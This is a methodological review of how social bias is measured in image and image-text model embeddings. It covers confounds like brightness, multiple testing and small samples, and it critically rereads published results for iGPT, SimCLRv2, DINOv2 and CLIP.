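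### Why random regrouping misses the problem

Steed and Caliskan checked for false positives. They pooled all 180 pictures from the flower-insect test, targets and attributes together, then randomly divided them into four new sets and ran the test, repeating this 1,000 times. Because the sets were random, every significant result was a false positive. The p-value was below 0.1 in 10.3% of the runs and below 0.01 in 1.2%, close to the 10% and 1% expected by chance.

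The check was almost certain to succeed, because a permutation test on random groupings gives p below 0.1 about a tenth of the time by construction. It was useful because a very different rate would have revealed a mistake in the code, but it could show little else.

Random regrouping cannot catch the brightness problem. The false positive arises only when bright faces are together in one set and bright scenes in another, and regrouping spreads bright and dark pictures evenly over all four sets. In the light-meter example, every set would have an average brightness of about 0.55, and the difference between the groups would disappear.

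The p value in the real test can't rule out an effect of brightness either, because it only accounts for chance differences between the groups. Here the difference in brightness is systematic, so adding more pictures with the same difference would lower p further.

### Running many tests

Even with perfect images, a threshold of 0.05 gives an average of one false positive in every 20 tests when there is no bias. If the tests are independent, running the 15 iEAT replications on an unbiased model has a 54% chance of producing at least one false positive, and running the full 39 tests has an 86% chance. Sirotkin and colleagues ran 39 tests on 13 kinds of network at six depths, for a total of 3,042 results. About 150 of those would have p-values below 0.05 even if none of the networks were biased.

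This arithmetic can also support a finding. Steed and Caliskan counted a human bias as replicated if either of their two models had it, and they accepted p values up to 0.1. Chance would produce at most three replications out of 15 on average, and they found eight. The untrained network showed 13 biases in 39 tests, where chance should produce only about two. Chance therefore doesn't explain either set of results as a whole, but a systematic feature of the pictures could explain both.

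A count of biases is hard to interpret when the tests share pictures. Five of the untrained network's 13 biases come from comparisons of White and Black people on pleasantness, and all five use the same 80 photographs. If the photographs of White people are brighter, the five tests will tend to come out positive together, and the five biases will reflect a single problem.

Agreement between models can also come from the choice of test images. Brinkmann, Swoboda and Bartelt (2023), in *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers*, ran the 15 tests on six vision transformers, networks that process a picture as a sequence of patches. All six placed thin people closer than fat people to pleasant pictures, with d between 0.64 and 1.75. But the models were tested on the same few photographs, so these aren't six independent confirmations, and the untrained ResNet-50 had a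 larger effect than any of them. The images don't fully determine the results, though. In the weapon test, identical images gave a d of 0.77 for one model and −1.58 for another.

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest for many tests, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 39 tests, this gives 0.05/39, or about 0.0013. With six pictures per group, only the most extreme of the 924 possible splits would pass (p = 0.0011), and with four per group, no split could. A tester who plans to run many tests therefore needs more pictures from the start, or should name one or two main tests in advance and label the others exploratory. Either way, the report should list every test run, including those without significant results.

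A p value close to the 0.05 threshold deserves little weight. When Sirotkin and colleagues repeated their p value calculations, with 10,000 random splits per test, the values changed by as much as 0.0135, enough to move such a result across the threshold.

### Objects and backgrounds

Steed and Caliskan's plain backgrounds remove a source of error that is present in everyday photographs. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) examined four collections of such photographs that researchers use to test for gender bias. They first measured how well a classifier could guess a person's gender without seeing the person. Given a list of the objects in the picture, it was right 71% to 81% of the time, depending on the collection, compared with 50% by chance. Given the background alone, with the person blacked out, it was right 58% to 66% of the time. With a thumbnail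 of 8 by 8 pixels, which preserves little more than the colours, it was right 56% to 68% of the time. With lighting, it was right 50% to 52% of the time in three of the collections and 60% in the fourth, PHASE.

They then altered one feature at a time and measured bias again. For CLIP and similar models, they looked at the gender balance among the 1,000 pictures closest to prompts such as "A photo of a doctor". Blacking out some of the objects changed the bias score by up to 25%, and blurring the background changed it by up to 51%. Changes in hue usually moved it by less than 5% and changes in brightness by less than 2%. After a slight blur, only one of one model's ten closest pictures for "A photo of an unkind person" remained in the top ten. People shown the altered pictures could still tell the person's gender.

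Hirota and colleagues conclude that current tests often measure how models respond to surroundings instead of gender, which goes slightly further than the evidence. Black boxes and blur remove all kinds of information, so a model might change its answers only because the images are harder to read. The percentages are also relative to the original score, and a small score can double and still be small. Still, across the CLIP-type models, the better a feature predicted gender, the more it tended to change the score (r = 0.54), as one would expect if the tests were partly measuring surroundings.

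The two studies' findings on brightness seem to conflict, probably because they tested different groups. In most of the collections, men and women appear in much the same light, so making every picture brighter or darker has little effect on the gap between them. In PHASE, where lighting helps to predict gender, changing it moved one CLIP model's score by as much as 13%. Skin tone depends on how much light a face reflects, so brightness is the first thing to check in a test about race. In a test about gender, the first things to check are objects and backgrounds.

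Hirota and colleagues don't believe anyone can build a collection without such side features, because nobody can label and balance them all. They recommend reporting the score along with how much it changes under these alterations. They would place more trust in a gender gap of 0.05 that changes by 10% than in a gap of 0.03 that changes by 50%.

### Face databases, rated pictures and synthetic faces

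Later studies have replaced search results with image collections made for psychology experiments. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues, 2025) took its faces from the Chicago Face Database, which has portraits of 597 people who stated their own race and gender, so these labels don't depend on search terms. For valence it used OASIS, a set of 900 pictures of animals, objects, scenes and people. Volunteers had rated each picture for pleasantness, so the tester no longer has to assume that a photograph found under a pleasant word is pleasant.

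Neither collection removes the brightness problem. Standardised portraits remove most differences other than the face, such as clothing, setting and pose, but the faces still differ in how light they are. A tester can't brighten the darker faces, because that would change the trait being tested. The valence pictures are easier to adjust. With 900 rated pictures, a tester should be able to choose pleasant and unpleasant sets with the same average brightness, for instance by including sunlit wreckage and pleasant scenes at night. It also makes sense to leave out the OASIS pictures that show people, since their race or gender could by itself create an association with the faces.

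Ghate and colleagues needed more faces than the database offers, so they blended pairs of faces from the same group until they had 1,000 pictures for each of six groups. Blending gives a smoother sample but adds no new people. A permutation test treats every picture as independent, so on blended faces it would give p values that are too low.

Synthetic faces give testers the most control over what differs between two images. A tester generates a face and then changes one trait, such as gender or skin tone, while keeping the pose, expression and lighting as constant as possible. The tester can then compare the embeddings of this matched pair directly, instead of comparing averages for two groups of different people. But image generators also learn from photographs, and Hirota and colleagues warn that generated pictures can introduce biases of their own. If the generator adds a smile whenever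 it makes a face more feminine, the tester will mistake the effect of the smile for an effect of gender. Testers should therefore check the pairs by eye or have people rate them for expression, age and attractiveness. Two faces with different skin tones will still differ in brightness, even if they match in every other way.

### Checks to run before believing a result

The following checks are ordered from least to most laborious. The first three look for effects caused by the pictures themselves, the fourth for calculation errors, and the last for results that depend on one particular choice of images.

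1. Run the test on an untrained network. Use the same architecture and the same layer as in the model under test, with random weights, and repeat this with several sets of random weights. In PyTorch's torchvision library, for example, `resnet50(weights=None)` creates such a network. If d is about as large as in the trained model, the test can't show that training caused the association. The trained model may still be biased, but it will take other pictures to find out.

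2. Shuffle the pixels of the target images. Move whole pixels, so that each keeps its colour, and run the test on both the untrained and the trained network. An association that survives comes from brightness, contrast or colour. One that disappears may still come from framing or background, as the career results did, and a trained network may also respond oddly to pictures that look like static.

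3. Match the brightness of the attribute images. Calculate the average pixel value of every picture and choose pleasant and unpleasant sets with the same mean and a similar spread. Then look within a single group: if the brighter photographs of White people also score as more pleasant than the darker ones, brightness is probably still affecting the result.

4. Regroup all the pictures at random 1,000 times. About 5% of the runs should give a p value below 0.05. A clearly different share points to a mistake in the code or to a problem with how it counts ties. The expected share says nothing about whether the pictures are suitable.

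5. Repeat the test with a second image set from a different source. If the first set came from a search engine, use a face database and rated valence pictures for the second. More results from the same search would probably have the same flaws. Decide beforehand what would count as agreement, and report both results even if they have opposite signs, as iGPT's two race tests did.

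## Reading the results for models trained on images alone

The best-known results for image-only models predate most of these checks, so readers have to apply the checks themselves. The oldest results concern gender bias in classifiers trained on labeled images, and came before anyone had run an association test on images.

### Classifiers trained on labels

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, measured how much a classifier's output reveals about a person's gender when the classifier's task has nothing to do with gender. They further trained an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on photographs from COCO, which has labels for 80 kinds of object, and imSitu, which has labels for what a person is doing. They then trained a second network, the attacker, to guess the person's gender from the classifier's scores alone. Half the test pictures showed men and half showed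 women, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Some of this information comes from the labels. In COCO, pictures with plates show women more often than men, so even a correct "plate" label is a hint that the picture shows a woman. Wang and colleagues therefore also trained attackers on the correct labels. They then discarded pictures until each label appeared about equally often with men and with women, and repeated the procedure.

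| Training pictures | Men, women | Gender guessed from correct labels | Gender guessed from classifier's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, all | 16,225, 6,601 | 67.7% | 70.5% |
| COCO, balanced | 3,078, 3,078 | 53.2% | 63.2% |
| imSitu, all | 14,199, 10,102 | 68.3% | 76.9% |
| imSitu, balanced | 7,342, 7,342 | 54.0% | 74.8% |

After balancing, the correct labels revealed almost nothing about gender, but the classifier's scores still revealed a good deal. Wang and colleagues think the cause is unlabelled things in the pictures. Suppose the pictures show equal numbers of men and women cooking, but children often appear in cooking scenes, and more often with women than with men. A classifier can then learn to treat children as a sign of cooking, and so give women higher cooking scores.

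Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They covered every person in COCO with a black box and retrained the classifier. The attacker was still right 64.0% of the time, keeping about two thirds of its advantage over guessing, so most of the information must have come from the rest of the scene.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that classifiers amplify the bias in their training data. Because a classifier makes mistakes, they made the comparison fair by randomly changing correct COCO labels until the labels were as inaccurate as the classifier. An attacker could guess gender from the altered labels 60.5% of the time, ten points less often than from the classifier's scores. But the scores are graded and the labels are only yes or no, so a classifier that gave plates a slightly higher score in pictures of women would reveal gender even if it never chose a different label. The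 ten-point gap therefore probably overstates the amplification. This objection does not affect the finding that gender can still be recovered after balancing.

These attackers predicted gender from the classifier's final scores, not its embeddings. To reduce the gender information in the embeddings, Wang and colleagues trained the classifier to do its task while making gender hard to predict from its last convolutional layer, just before the embedding. The attackers' accuracy at predicting gender from the scores then fell from 70.5% to 64.9% for COCO and from 76.9% to 62.7% for imSitu. The classifier's own performance dropped by only one or two points, so the original network had evidently carried gender information that added little to its performance.

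Gender can be recoverable from embeddings that don't associate men or women with a particular idea. If every embedding had an extra entry set to 1 for men, −1 for women and 0 for all career and family pictures, anyone could read gender from it perfectly, but it would bring neither group closer to career or family. An association test is needed to find out whether the differences between men and women line up with the differences between two ideas.

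### The iEAT results for iGPT and SimCLRv2

Steed and Caliskan ran 15 such tests on two models trained on ImageNet pictures without their labels. The nine tests of gender, race and ethnicity are below. A positive d means that the first target is closer to the first attribute, relative to the second target.

| Targets | Attributes | Images per target, per attribute | iGPT, d (p) | SimCLRv2, d (p) |
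|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, women | Career, family | 40, 21 | 0.62 (below 0.01) | 0.74 (below 0.001) |
| Men, women | Science, liberal arts | 40, 21 | 0.44 (0.02) | −0.10 (0.67) |
| European Americans, African Americans | Pleasant, unpleasant | 6, 55 | −0.62 (0.85) | −0.57 (0.83) |
| Light skin, dark skin | Pleasant, unpleasant | 7, 55 | 1.26 (below 0.01) | −0.19 (0.71) |
| White people, Black people | Tools, weapons | 6, 7 | 0.86 (0.07) | 1.38 (below 0.01) |
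| White people, Black people | Tools, weapons (modern) | 6, 9 | 0.88 (0.06) | 1.28 (0.01) |
| Other people, Arab-Muslims | Pleasant, unpleasant | 10, 55 | 0.86 (0.02) | 1.06 (below 0.01) |
| European Americans, Asian Americans | American, foreign | 6, 6 | 0.25 (0.34) | 0.47 (0.21) |
| European Americans, Native Americans | US, world | 8, 5 | −0.33 (0.73) | −0.19 (0.65) |

At the study's threshold of 0.1, eight of the 15 tests were significant in at least one model. All eight were significant in iGPT, and five were also significant in SimCLRv2: the career test, the Arab-Muslim test, the two weapon tests, and the flower-insect test. At the usual threshold of 0.05, only the career and Arab-Muslim tests were significant in both models. The two weapon tests are versions of the same test, and the flower-insect test has no social content, so the models share at most three social biases.

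The career result is the best evidence of gender bias here. It is based on 40 pictures per group, appears in both models, and remained in iGPT when the pictures showed equal numbers of White and Black people. However, an untrained ResNet-50 also had an effect of 0.62 on these pictures. SimCLRv2 is a ResNet too, so training may explain little of its 0.74 effect. The evidence for a science stereotype is much weaker, because the effect is absent from SimCLRv2 and fell to zero in iGPT with the racially balanced pictures.

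The weapon result hardly changed with the modernised objects, but it is based on six faces per group. The original version of the test gave strongly negative results in iGPT's last layer and in one of the vision transformers tested later, so it is hard to treat the weapon result as a general property of image-only models.

iGPT's skin-tone result looks doubtful given its result on the flower test. Its embeddings barely place flowers closer than insects to pleasant pictures (d = 0.34, p = 0.07), yet the same pleasant pictures produce an effect of 1.26 for skin tone and 1.67 for weight. In SimCLRv2, flowers have an effect of 1.69, while skin tone and weight have small negative effects. If the pleasant and unpleasant pictures measured pleasantness, SimCLRv2 should be the more trustworthy model because it separates flowers from insects better, and it has no skin-tone bias on this test.

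Steed and Caliskan suggest that training with colour distortion and blurring makes SimCLRv2's embeddings better suited to recognising concrete objects than to picking up implicit social patterns. Colour distortion should also make an encoder less sensitive to brightness, which may explain why only iGPT has the skin-tone result.

The Arab-Muslim result has less of this problem because it is also significant in SimCLRv2. But the test used only ten pictures per group, so it needs repeating with different pictures.

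All seven tests without a significant result in either model had between four and nine pictures per target. A rough calculation with the t distribution puts the smallest effect that would reach p < 0.05 at about d = 0.95 with six pictures per group, compared with about 0.37 with 40. A test with six pictures per group would therefore miss even a conventionally large effect of 0.8. The small tests of age, disability, sexuality and religion cannot show that these biases are absent.

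### Two race tests with opposite signs

In the race test, iGPT's effect went from −0.62 with six pictures per group to 1.16 with 40. Sample size is unlikely to explain the difference. If both sets of pictures were random draws from the same population, a disagreement this large should occur less than 1% of the time. The small test is still inconclusive on its own, because a two-sided test would have given a p value of about 0.3 in each model, which is compatible with no bias or with a moderate bias in either direction.

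The two sets more likely contain different kinds of pictures. The six pictures per group came from the original IAT and the 40 from image searches, whose results may share particular clothing, poses and lighting. An untrained ResNet-50 showed an effect of 0.95 on the larger set, so much of the 1.16 could come from the photographs themselves.

The small test gives no evidence that either model is biased in favour of White people, but it cannot rule that out. The large test shows that iGPT's embeddings of these 80 photographs differ in how close they are to these particular pleasant and unpleasant pictures. Neither test justifies the conclusion that models trained on images alone associate Black people with unpleasantness.

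### Combinations of race and gender

Steed and Caliskan tested iGPT for intersectional bias using the larger set of photographs, which has 20 pictures each of White men, White women, Black men and Black women. The table gives their results with the groups in a consistent order. An asterisk marks a p value below 0.05 in the direction they tested, and a dash marks a comparison they did not run.

| Comparison | Pleasant over unpleasant, d | Career over family, d | Science over liberal arts, d |
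|---|---|---|---|
| Men, women | −0.39* | 0.81* | 0.00 |
| White people, Black people | 1.16* | – | – |
| White men, White women | −0.79* | 0.97* | −0.37 |
| White men, Black men | 0.88* | −0.89* | 0.49 |
| White men, Black women | 0.83* | 0.20 | 0.80* |
| White women, Black women | 1.51* | – | – |
| White women, Black men | 1.46* | – | – |
| Black men, Black women | −0.17 | – | – |

Steed and Caliskan write that the difference in valence between White and Black women is insignificant, but their table lists a d of 1.51 with p below 0.001. Both the claim and the figures appear in the version prepared for the 2021 FAccT conference.

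The other results show that the table is right. A picture's score depends only on that picture and the attribute pictures, so the gaps between group averages add up. White women scored well above White men (0.79), who scored well above Black women (0.83). If the groups have a similar spread, the combined gap between White and Black women corresponds to a d of about 1.3, which would be highly significant with 20 pictures per group. The text also calls the 1.46 between White women and Black men the largest valence bias in the study, although 1.51 is larger.

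The error matters because Steed and Caliskan were testing three predictions from research on people's stereotypes. The first is that combinations of race and gender produce biases beyond the sum of the separate race and gender biases. The second is that racial bias in general resembles the bias between White and Black men more than the bias between White and Black women. The third is that gender bias in general resembles the bias between White men and White women. An insignificant result for White and Black women would have strongly supported the second prediction. The actual effect is larger for women (1.51) than for men (0.88), and the overall effect (1.16) is between the two.

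This design can hardly test the second and third predictions. The "White people" and "Black people" sets each contain equal numbers of men and women, so the average gap between the races is exactly halfway between the men's gap and the women's gap, whatever the model has learned. Effect sizes for race can be closer to the men's or the women's only because the groups differ in spread. A better test would compare the subgroups with pictures of "women" or "Black people" chosen without specifying the other trait, because those pictures would show which subgroup represents the whole group.

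The first prediction is testable, but the evidence for it is weak. The valence effect between women and men is 0.79 among White people and 0.17 among Black people. Only the first is significant, but this does not show that the two effects differ. With only 20 pictures per group, a difference of that size would arise by chance about one time in eight.

The career results, which Steed and Caliskan describe as contradictory, fit a simple pattern. Black men are closest to career, White men and Black women are roughly level, and White women are closest to family. Steed and Caliskan did not compare Black men with Black women, but adding up the gaps gives a d of about 1.0, almost the same as the 0.97 for White people. Being male moves a picture toward career by about the same amount for Black and White people, and being Black does so by about the same amount for men and women, so the results don't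 show an intersectional effect. Steed and Caliskan suggest that ImageNet has too few photographs of Black men with attributes that don't fit the male stereotype. Another possible explanation is clothing in the test images, since a search that returned more Black men in suits would have the same effect.

The science results come closest to showing a true interaction between race and gender. The overall d of 0.00 averages two opposite gaps, and an average over mixed groups can hide a bias in each of them. White women were somewhat closer to science than White men, while by the same arithmetic Black men were closer to science than Black women, by about as much. Such a reversal would occur by chance about one time in ten, so it needs a larger test before it counts as a finding.

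### Completing pictures of faces

iGPT can also generate images, which let Steed and Caliskan look for stereotypes without choosing any attribute pictures. They took ten artificial portraits, five that looked male and five that looked female, and cut each off below the neck. iGPT then filled in the missing part eight times per portrait, which gave 40 completions for each gender.

Of the 40 completions of women, 21 (52.5%) showed a bikini or a low-cut top. Of the 40 completions of men, 3 (7.5%) showed a bare chest or a low-cut top, 17 (42.5%) showed a suit or other career clothing, and one showed a man holding a gun.

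The contrast is large, but the exact percentages are very uncertain. The 52.5% would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way even if all 40 completions were independent, and they aren't, because eight completions continue each portrait. A face or the visible edge of a collar could influence all eight. It would be safest to count by portrait, but there are only five portraits of each gender, and the paper gives no results per portrait. The images are also only 32 by 32 pixels, so deciding whether a neckline is low takes some judgment. The paper doesn't say how many of the women's completions showed career clothing, so the 42.5% for men can't be compared with a figure for women.

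The experiment makes the results for iGPT's last layer harder to interpret. The career test gave a d of only 0.04 there, and the model uses that layer to choose each new pixel, so a developer who tested the layer before releasing an image-completion tool might have expected little gender stereotyping. Anyone with a generative model should check its output as well as its embeddings.

### DINOv2 and DINOv3

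iGPT and SimCLRv2 date from 2020, and developers looking for an image-only encoder today are more likely to choose one of Meta's newer DINO models. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published association test of DINOv2 or DINOv3. The existing studies measure other things, and it would be a mistake to cite them as evidence that these models have no such bias.

The closest thing to an association test is a test of harmful labels, which Goyal, Duval and colleagues used on SEER, an earlier family of image-only models, in *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* (2022). They also used cosine similarity to find the nearest match for each face in a database of 24,108 others, then checked whether the two people had the same gender. This second test compares error rates between groups and doesn't measure associations.

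Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) applied the label test to their own model, DINOv2. They left the encoder unchanged and trained a new last layer to choose among 619 ImageNet categories, which they sorted into four types: human, possibly human, non-human and crime. "Possibly human" covers things people wear or have, such as scarves, glasses and beards. They then classified 2,955 images of people and, for each image, kept the labels in the top five that had a probability of at least 0.1.

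No group received non-human labels, and crime labels appeared in only two cases, where bars in the background looked like prison bars. Between 48% and 52% of men received a "possibly human" label, compared with 16% to 17% of women, mainly because of the beard category. Men also received "human" labels less often than women (84% to 86%, compared with 97% to 98%). Perhaps "beard" took probability that would otherwise have gone to a human label. Differences by skin tone were small, about two percentage points or less for "human" labels.

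Oquab and colleagues see no clear pattern of bias against any group, but say a more thorough evaluation might reveal flaws. The test detects only grossly insulting labels, so a model could pass it and still place men closer to offices and women closer to kitchens. The new last layer was trained on ImageNet labels, so the result depends on those labels as well as on the encoder.

In its fairness analysis of the successor model, *DINOv3* (2025) compares performance only by income and region, not by gender or race. The largest version scored 69.6 on pictures from low-income households and 90.9 on those from high-income ones. It scored 76.7 for Africa and 90.7 for Europe.

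In the more recent *When Pointing Becomes Profiling*, Azizi, Razmara and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on DINOv2's embeddings of 30,000 faces and tested them on about 11,000 others. The classifiers identified gender correctly 90.2% of the time, compared with 52.9% for always guessing the more common gender. They identified race, from seven groups, 60.6% of the time, compared with 19.0% for always guessing the most common group. DINOv2 therefore encodes both traits even though it was trained without labels for either, as one would expect of a good encoder. As with the classifiers of Wang and colleagues, this result alone does not show that the embeddings associate gender or race with anything else.

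Azizi and colleagues mainly studied SteerViT, a system that adds text layers to DINOv2 so that it highlights the part of a picture a user describes. With the text switched off, the system runs on unmodified DINOv2 features. In this mode, when shown grids of two men and two women, it highlighted a woman about 55% of the time, close to an even split. When shown four women of different races, it highlighted the Black woman 21.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. With the text layers on and the prompt "the person", it highlighted a woman only 15.4% of the time.

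The stereotyped behaviour therefore depended on the added layers. This is somewhat reassuring about which people stand out to DINOv2, but it doesn't replace an association test. With the text turned off, there was no concept such as "career" or "crime" to compare the faces with, so the experiment could not have detected an association between faces and concepts.

Running the missing test would be fairly easy, since the iEAT pictures and code are public and the DINO models can compute the embeddings. However, in the largest DINOv3 model, a few entries of the output are extremely large for every picture. If an embedding had 1,000 entries of about 1 or −1 and one entry of about 100, two unrelated pictures would have a cosine similarity of about 0.91, and small variations in the large entry could outweigh everything else in the association scores. The model's final normalisation step shrinks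 these entries, and *DINOv3* recommends applying it to the last layer's output. For earlier layers, the paper reports that this step can hurt performance and that rescaling each entry across a set of pictures works better.

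## Reading the results for models trained on images and captions

Researchers have run many more bias tests on image-text models than on image-only ones, partly because the tests are easier to set up. CLIP's text encoder can embed the word "pleasant", so researchers don't have to find 55 photographs to represent it. Words also seem to capture valence well. *Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI* (Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan, 2022) scored the 900 OASIS pictures by their similarity to 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words, and the scores had a correlation of 0.77 with people's ratings. Using words also prevents a pleasant photograph from matching a pale face merely because both are bright, although CLIP may have learned from captions to match dark pictures with gloomy words.

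The drawback is that the score now depends on two encoders. A man's face might lie close to "terrorist" because the image encoder groups it with news photographs of attacks, or because the text encoder places "terrorist" near the words for his ethnic group. A tester can't tell which from the score alone. Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, also compared CLIP's text embeddings of adjectives and found that opposites, such as "powerful" and "powerless", were not significantly less similar than words with related meanings. A face close to "friendly" may therefore be just as close to "unfriendly", and a tester who scores only one of the words won't notice.

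Most of the best-known findings date from 2021 to 2024 and concern the original CLIP or models of its generation. They show what this kind of training can produce, but they may not hold for newer models, which need to be tested separately.

### Labels that compete for a face

Radford and colleagues acknowledged from the start that training on unfiltered internet pictures and text had given CLIP many social biases. *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021), written mostly by staff of CLIP's developer, OpenAI, tested the model for bias by gender, race and age. It used 10,000 faces from FairFace, a collection of Flickr photographs balanced across seven racial groups. For each face, CLIP had to choose one of 21 labels: 14 combinations of race and gender, four non-human labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three crime labels ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious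 person"). CLIP chose a crime label for 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women. The table gives the percentages by race.

| Faces | Crime label | Non-human label |
|---|---|---|
| White | 24.9 | 5.5 |
| Indian | 24.4 | 7.6 |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7 | 2.0 |
| Black | 16.4 | 14.4 |
| Latino | 10.8 | 3.7 |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| East Asian | 1.3 | 0.0 |

CLIP gave crime labels to White people more often than to any other group, but these percentages can't rank the groups by how closely CLIP associates them with crime. Each face gets only one label, so it gets a crime label only if that label scores higher than all the labels for race and gender. In an earlier test on FairFace, as Wolfe and colleagues note, CLIP gave the White label to only 58.3% of White faces, while 91.3% of the other faces got the label for their own group. A White face whose own label fits poorly is more likely to get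 some other label, including "criminal".

The same reasoning makes the result for Black faces look worse. CLIP matched non-White faces with their race labels much more reliably, yet it still gave a non-human label the highest score for 14.4% of the Black faces.

The results changed considerably when Agarwal and colleagues added a single label, "child", to the list, although the embeddings of the faces stayed the same. The share of people aged 10 to 19 who received a crime or non-human label fell from 29.5% to 14.7%, while the share for people in their thirties hardly changed (13.9% to 13.4%).

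The results also depend on the probability cut-off for counting a label. For photographs of members of the US Congress, the most probable labels for both genders were words such as "lawmaker". When Agarwal and colleagues also counted labels with a probability as low as 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. A product that shows only the top label would hide these associations, but a search engine that ranks pictures by similarity might expose them.

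### White as the default

CLIP's weak White label is part of a wider pattern that Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan found while studying mixed-race faces. They tested women's and men's faces separately. They used an image generator to blend Black, Asian and Latino portraits from the Chicago Face Database into White ones in steps of 5%, which gave 1,000 series of 21 pictures for each pairing. They then checked whether each picture was closer to "a photo of a White person" or to the same phrase with the other group's name.

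At the halfway point, CLIP preferred the non-White label for 89.1% of the Asian-White women, 75.8% of the Latina-White women and 69.7% of the Black-White women. For men, the figures were 47.2%, 45.2% and 53.8%. Wolfe and colleagues interpret this as hypodescent, the social rule that assigns people of mixed ancestry to the group with lower status. There is little sign of it for men, whereas psychologists have found that people apply the rule more strongly to men than to women.

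The similarities suggest a simpler mechanism. In the Black-White male series, similarity to the White label stayed almost constant, while similarity to the Black label fell as the faces became Whiter. CLIP's choice changes where the two similarities are equal, which need not be halfway through the series. Different wording could raise or lower either similarity. When Wolfe and colleagues added the label "mixed race", CLIP on average preferred it for the pictures in the middle. The halfway picture is also halfway only in the generator's numbers, and people might not see it as an even mix.

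The flat line is arguably the more important finding. Similarity to the White label rose and fell with similarity to "a photo of a person", with correlations of 0.60 to 0.82 across the six pairings, compared with only 0.11 to 0.40 for the other groups' labels. CLIP thus treats "White person" as nearly the same as "person", probably because captions rarely mention that somebody is White. Hausladen and colleagues found the same pattern in other pictures. CLIP matched 33% to 54% of White faces, depending on the collection, to a caption that didn't mention race, but no more than about 4% of Black or Asian faces. The study used the same version of CLIP, so it confirms the result for new pictures but not for other models.

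Wolfe and colleagues also report that the closer a face was to the Black label, the closer it was to unpleasant words, with a correlation of 0.48 for men and 0.41 for women. The corresponding correlations were negative for Asian faces (−0.43 and −0.22) and close to zero for Latino faces. The p values, below 10⁻⁹⁰, are too low because the faces are blends. The ML-EAT study later reversed CLIP's racial valence bias just by lengthening the prompt, so these correlations may also depend on wording.

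In *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) asked whether the default extends to nationality. They tested only race, in CLIP and two slightly later models: BLIP, which can also write captions and answer questions, and SLIP, which adds self-supervised training on images. The faces again came from the Chicago Face Database, whose volunteers were all recruited in the United States. Each cell below gives d for CLIP, BLIP and SLIP, in that order. A positive value means White faces are closer to the words, and an asterisk marks a non-significant result.

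| Words | White, Asian | White, Black | White, Latino |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We" words over "they" words | 0.46, 0.51, 0.64 | −0.01\*, 0.34, 0.49 | 0.45, 0.65, −0.49 |
| Someone who is patriotic | 0.28, 0.56, 0.35 | 0.52, 0.32, 1.23 | 0.62, 0.29, 0.15\* |
| An immigrant to America | −1.19, −1.03, −1.06 | −0.22, −1.50, 0.12\* | −1.41, −1.38, −1.71 |
| Someone who treats people of all races equally | −1.31, −0.97, 0.84 | −1.96, −3.10, 1.05 | −0.37, −1.09, 0.05\* |

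The immigrant result is the most solid, since Asian and Latino faces were much closer than White faces to that phrase in all three models. The "we" result is less uniform than the paper's abstract suggests: CLIP shows no difference between White and Black faces, and SLIP places Latino faces closer to "we". (Values beyond 2 are possible because this version of d divides by the spread within each group.)

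Wolfe and Caliskan interpret the last row as evidence that CLIP and BLIP associate White Americans less with a commitment to equality, as people did in earlier surveys. But the result could also come from the word "races" in the phrase, because a model that treats White as the default may match any mention of race with faces that aren't White.

BLIP's answers differed much more between groups. When asked whether the person in the picture was American, it answered yes for 97% of White, 68% of Black, 61% of Latino and 3% of Asian volunteers. Yet its d comparing White and Asian faces on "we" words was only 0.51, which is another reason not to read d as a measure of practical effect.

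Two of the paper's other results should be read with more caution. An image generator guided by CLIP lightened Black volunteers' skin by 35% when the prompt was "an American person", but it also lightened White volunteers' skin by 16%, so part of the change is unrelated to race. The study also reports that White people's average IAT score in a state correlates more closely with the share of Black faces CLIP picks for that state (0.64) than with the actual Black population (0.60). With only 50 states and the District of Columbia, that difference is too small to be meaningful.

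### Women's bodies, jobs and the nearest 100 faces

iGPT's completed portraits showed that image-only models can sexualise women. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) raised the question of whether training on images and text together makes this worse. Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data*, tested nine CLIP-type models for sexual objectification, which means treating a person as a body and disregarding their feelings. The study, which covers only gender, used photographs of women showing emotions. The models associated these emotions more strongly with fully clothed women than with partly clothed women, with d above 0.8 for anger and above 0.5 for sadness.

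That test compares women with other women, so it can't show whether the models would treat partly clothed men the same way. In another test, pictures of female scientists, doctors and executives were closer to sexual descriptions than pictures of men in the same jobs were. The study doesn't answer the original question, because all nine models learned from images and text together.

Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, looked for both gender and race bias with a far larger vocabulary. Their list, So-B-IT, has 374 words in ten categories, including occupation, crime and religion. They put each word into a prompt such as "a photo of a bossy person", found the 100 FairFace pictures closest to it, and measured how evenly the groups were represented among them:

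evenness = −Σ p(g) log p(g) / log n

Here p(g) is the share of the 100 pictures that show group g, and n is the number of groups. The formula gives 1 for 50 men and 50 women, 0.47 for a 90 to 10 split, and 0 for 100 pictures of one gender.

The results cover four CLIP-type models. Gender bias was by far the strongest for occupations, and race bias for religion, politics and education. In OpenCLIP, an open version trained on the public LAION data, more than half of the 100 faces closest to "homemaker" were Indian women, who make up about 7% of the face collection. "Terrorist" was closer to Middle Eastern faces than to all the others, with an effect size (d) of 1.05. The effect was nearly as large as the 1.14 between East Asian faces and "oriental", a word that directly names the group.

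Counting only the 100 nearest faces makes a difference between groups look bigger than it is across the whole collection. Suppose 100,000 faces come equally from two groups, each group's scores follow a bell curve, and one group scores half a standard deviation higher on average. About 85 of the top 100 faces would come from that group, even though the two groups' scores mostly overlap. This measure suits image search, where users see only the top results, but d is the better guide for anything else.

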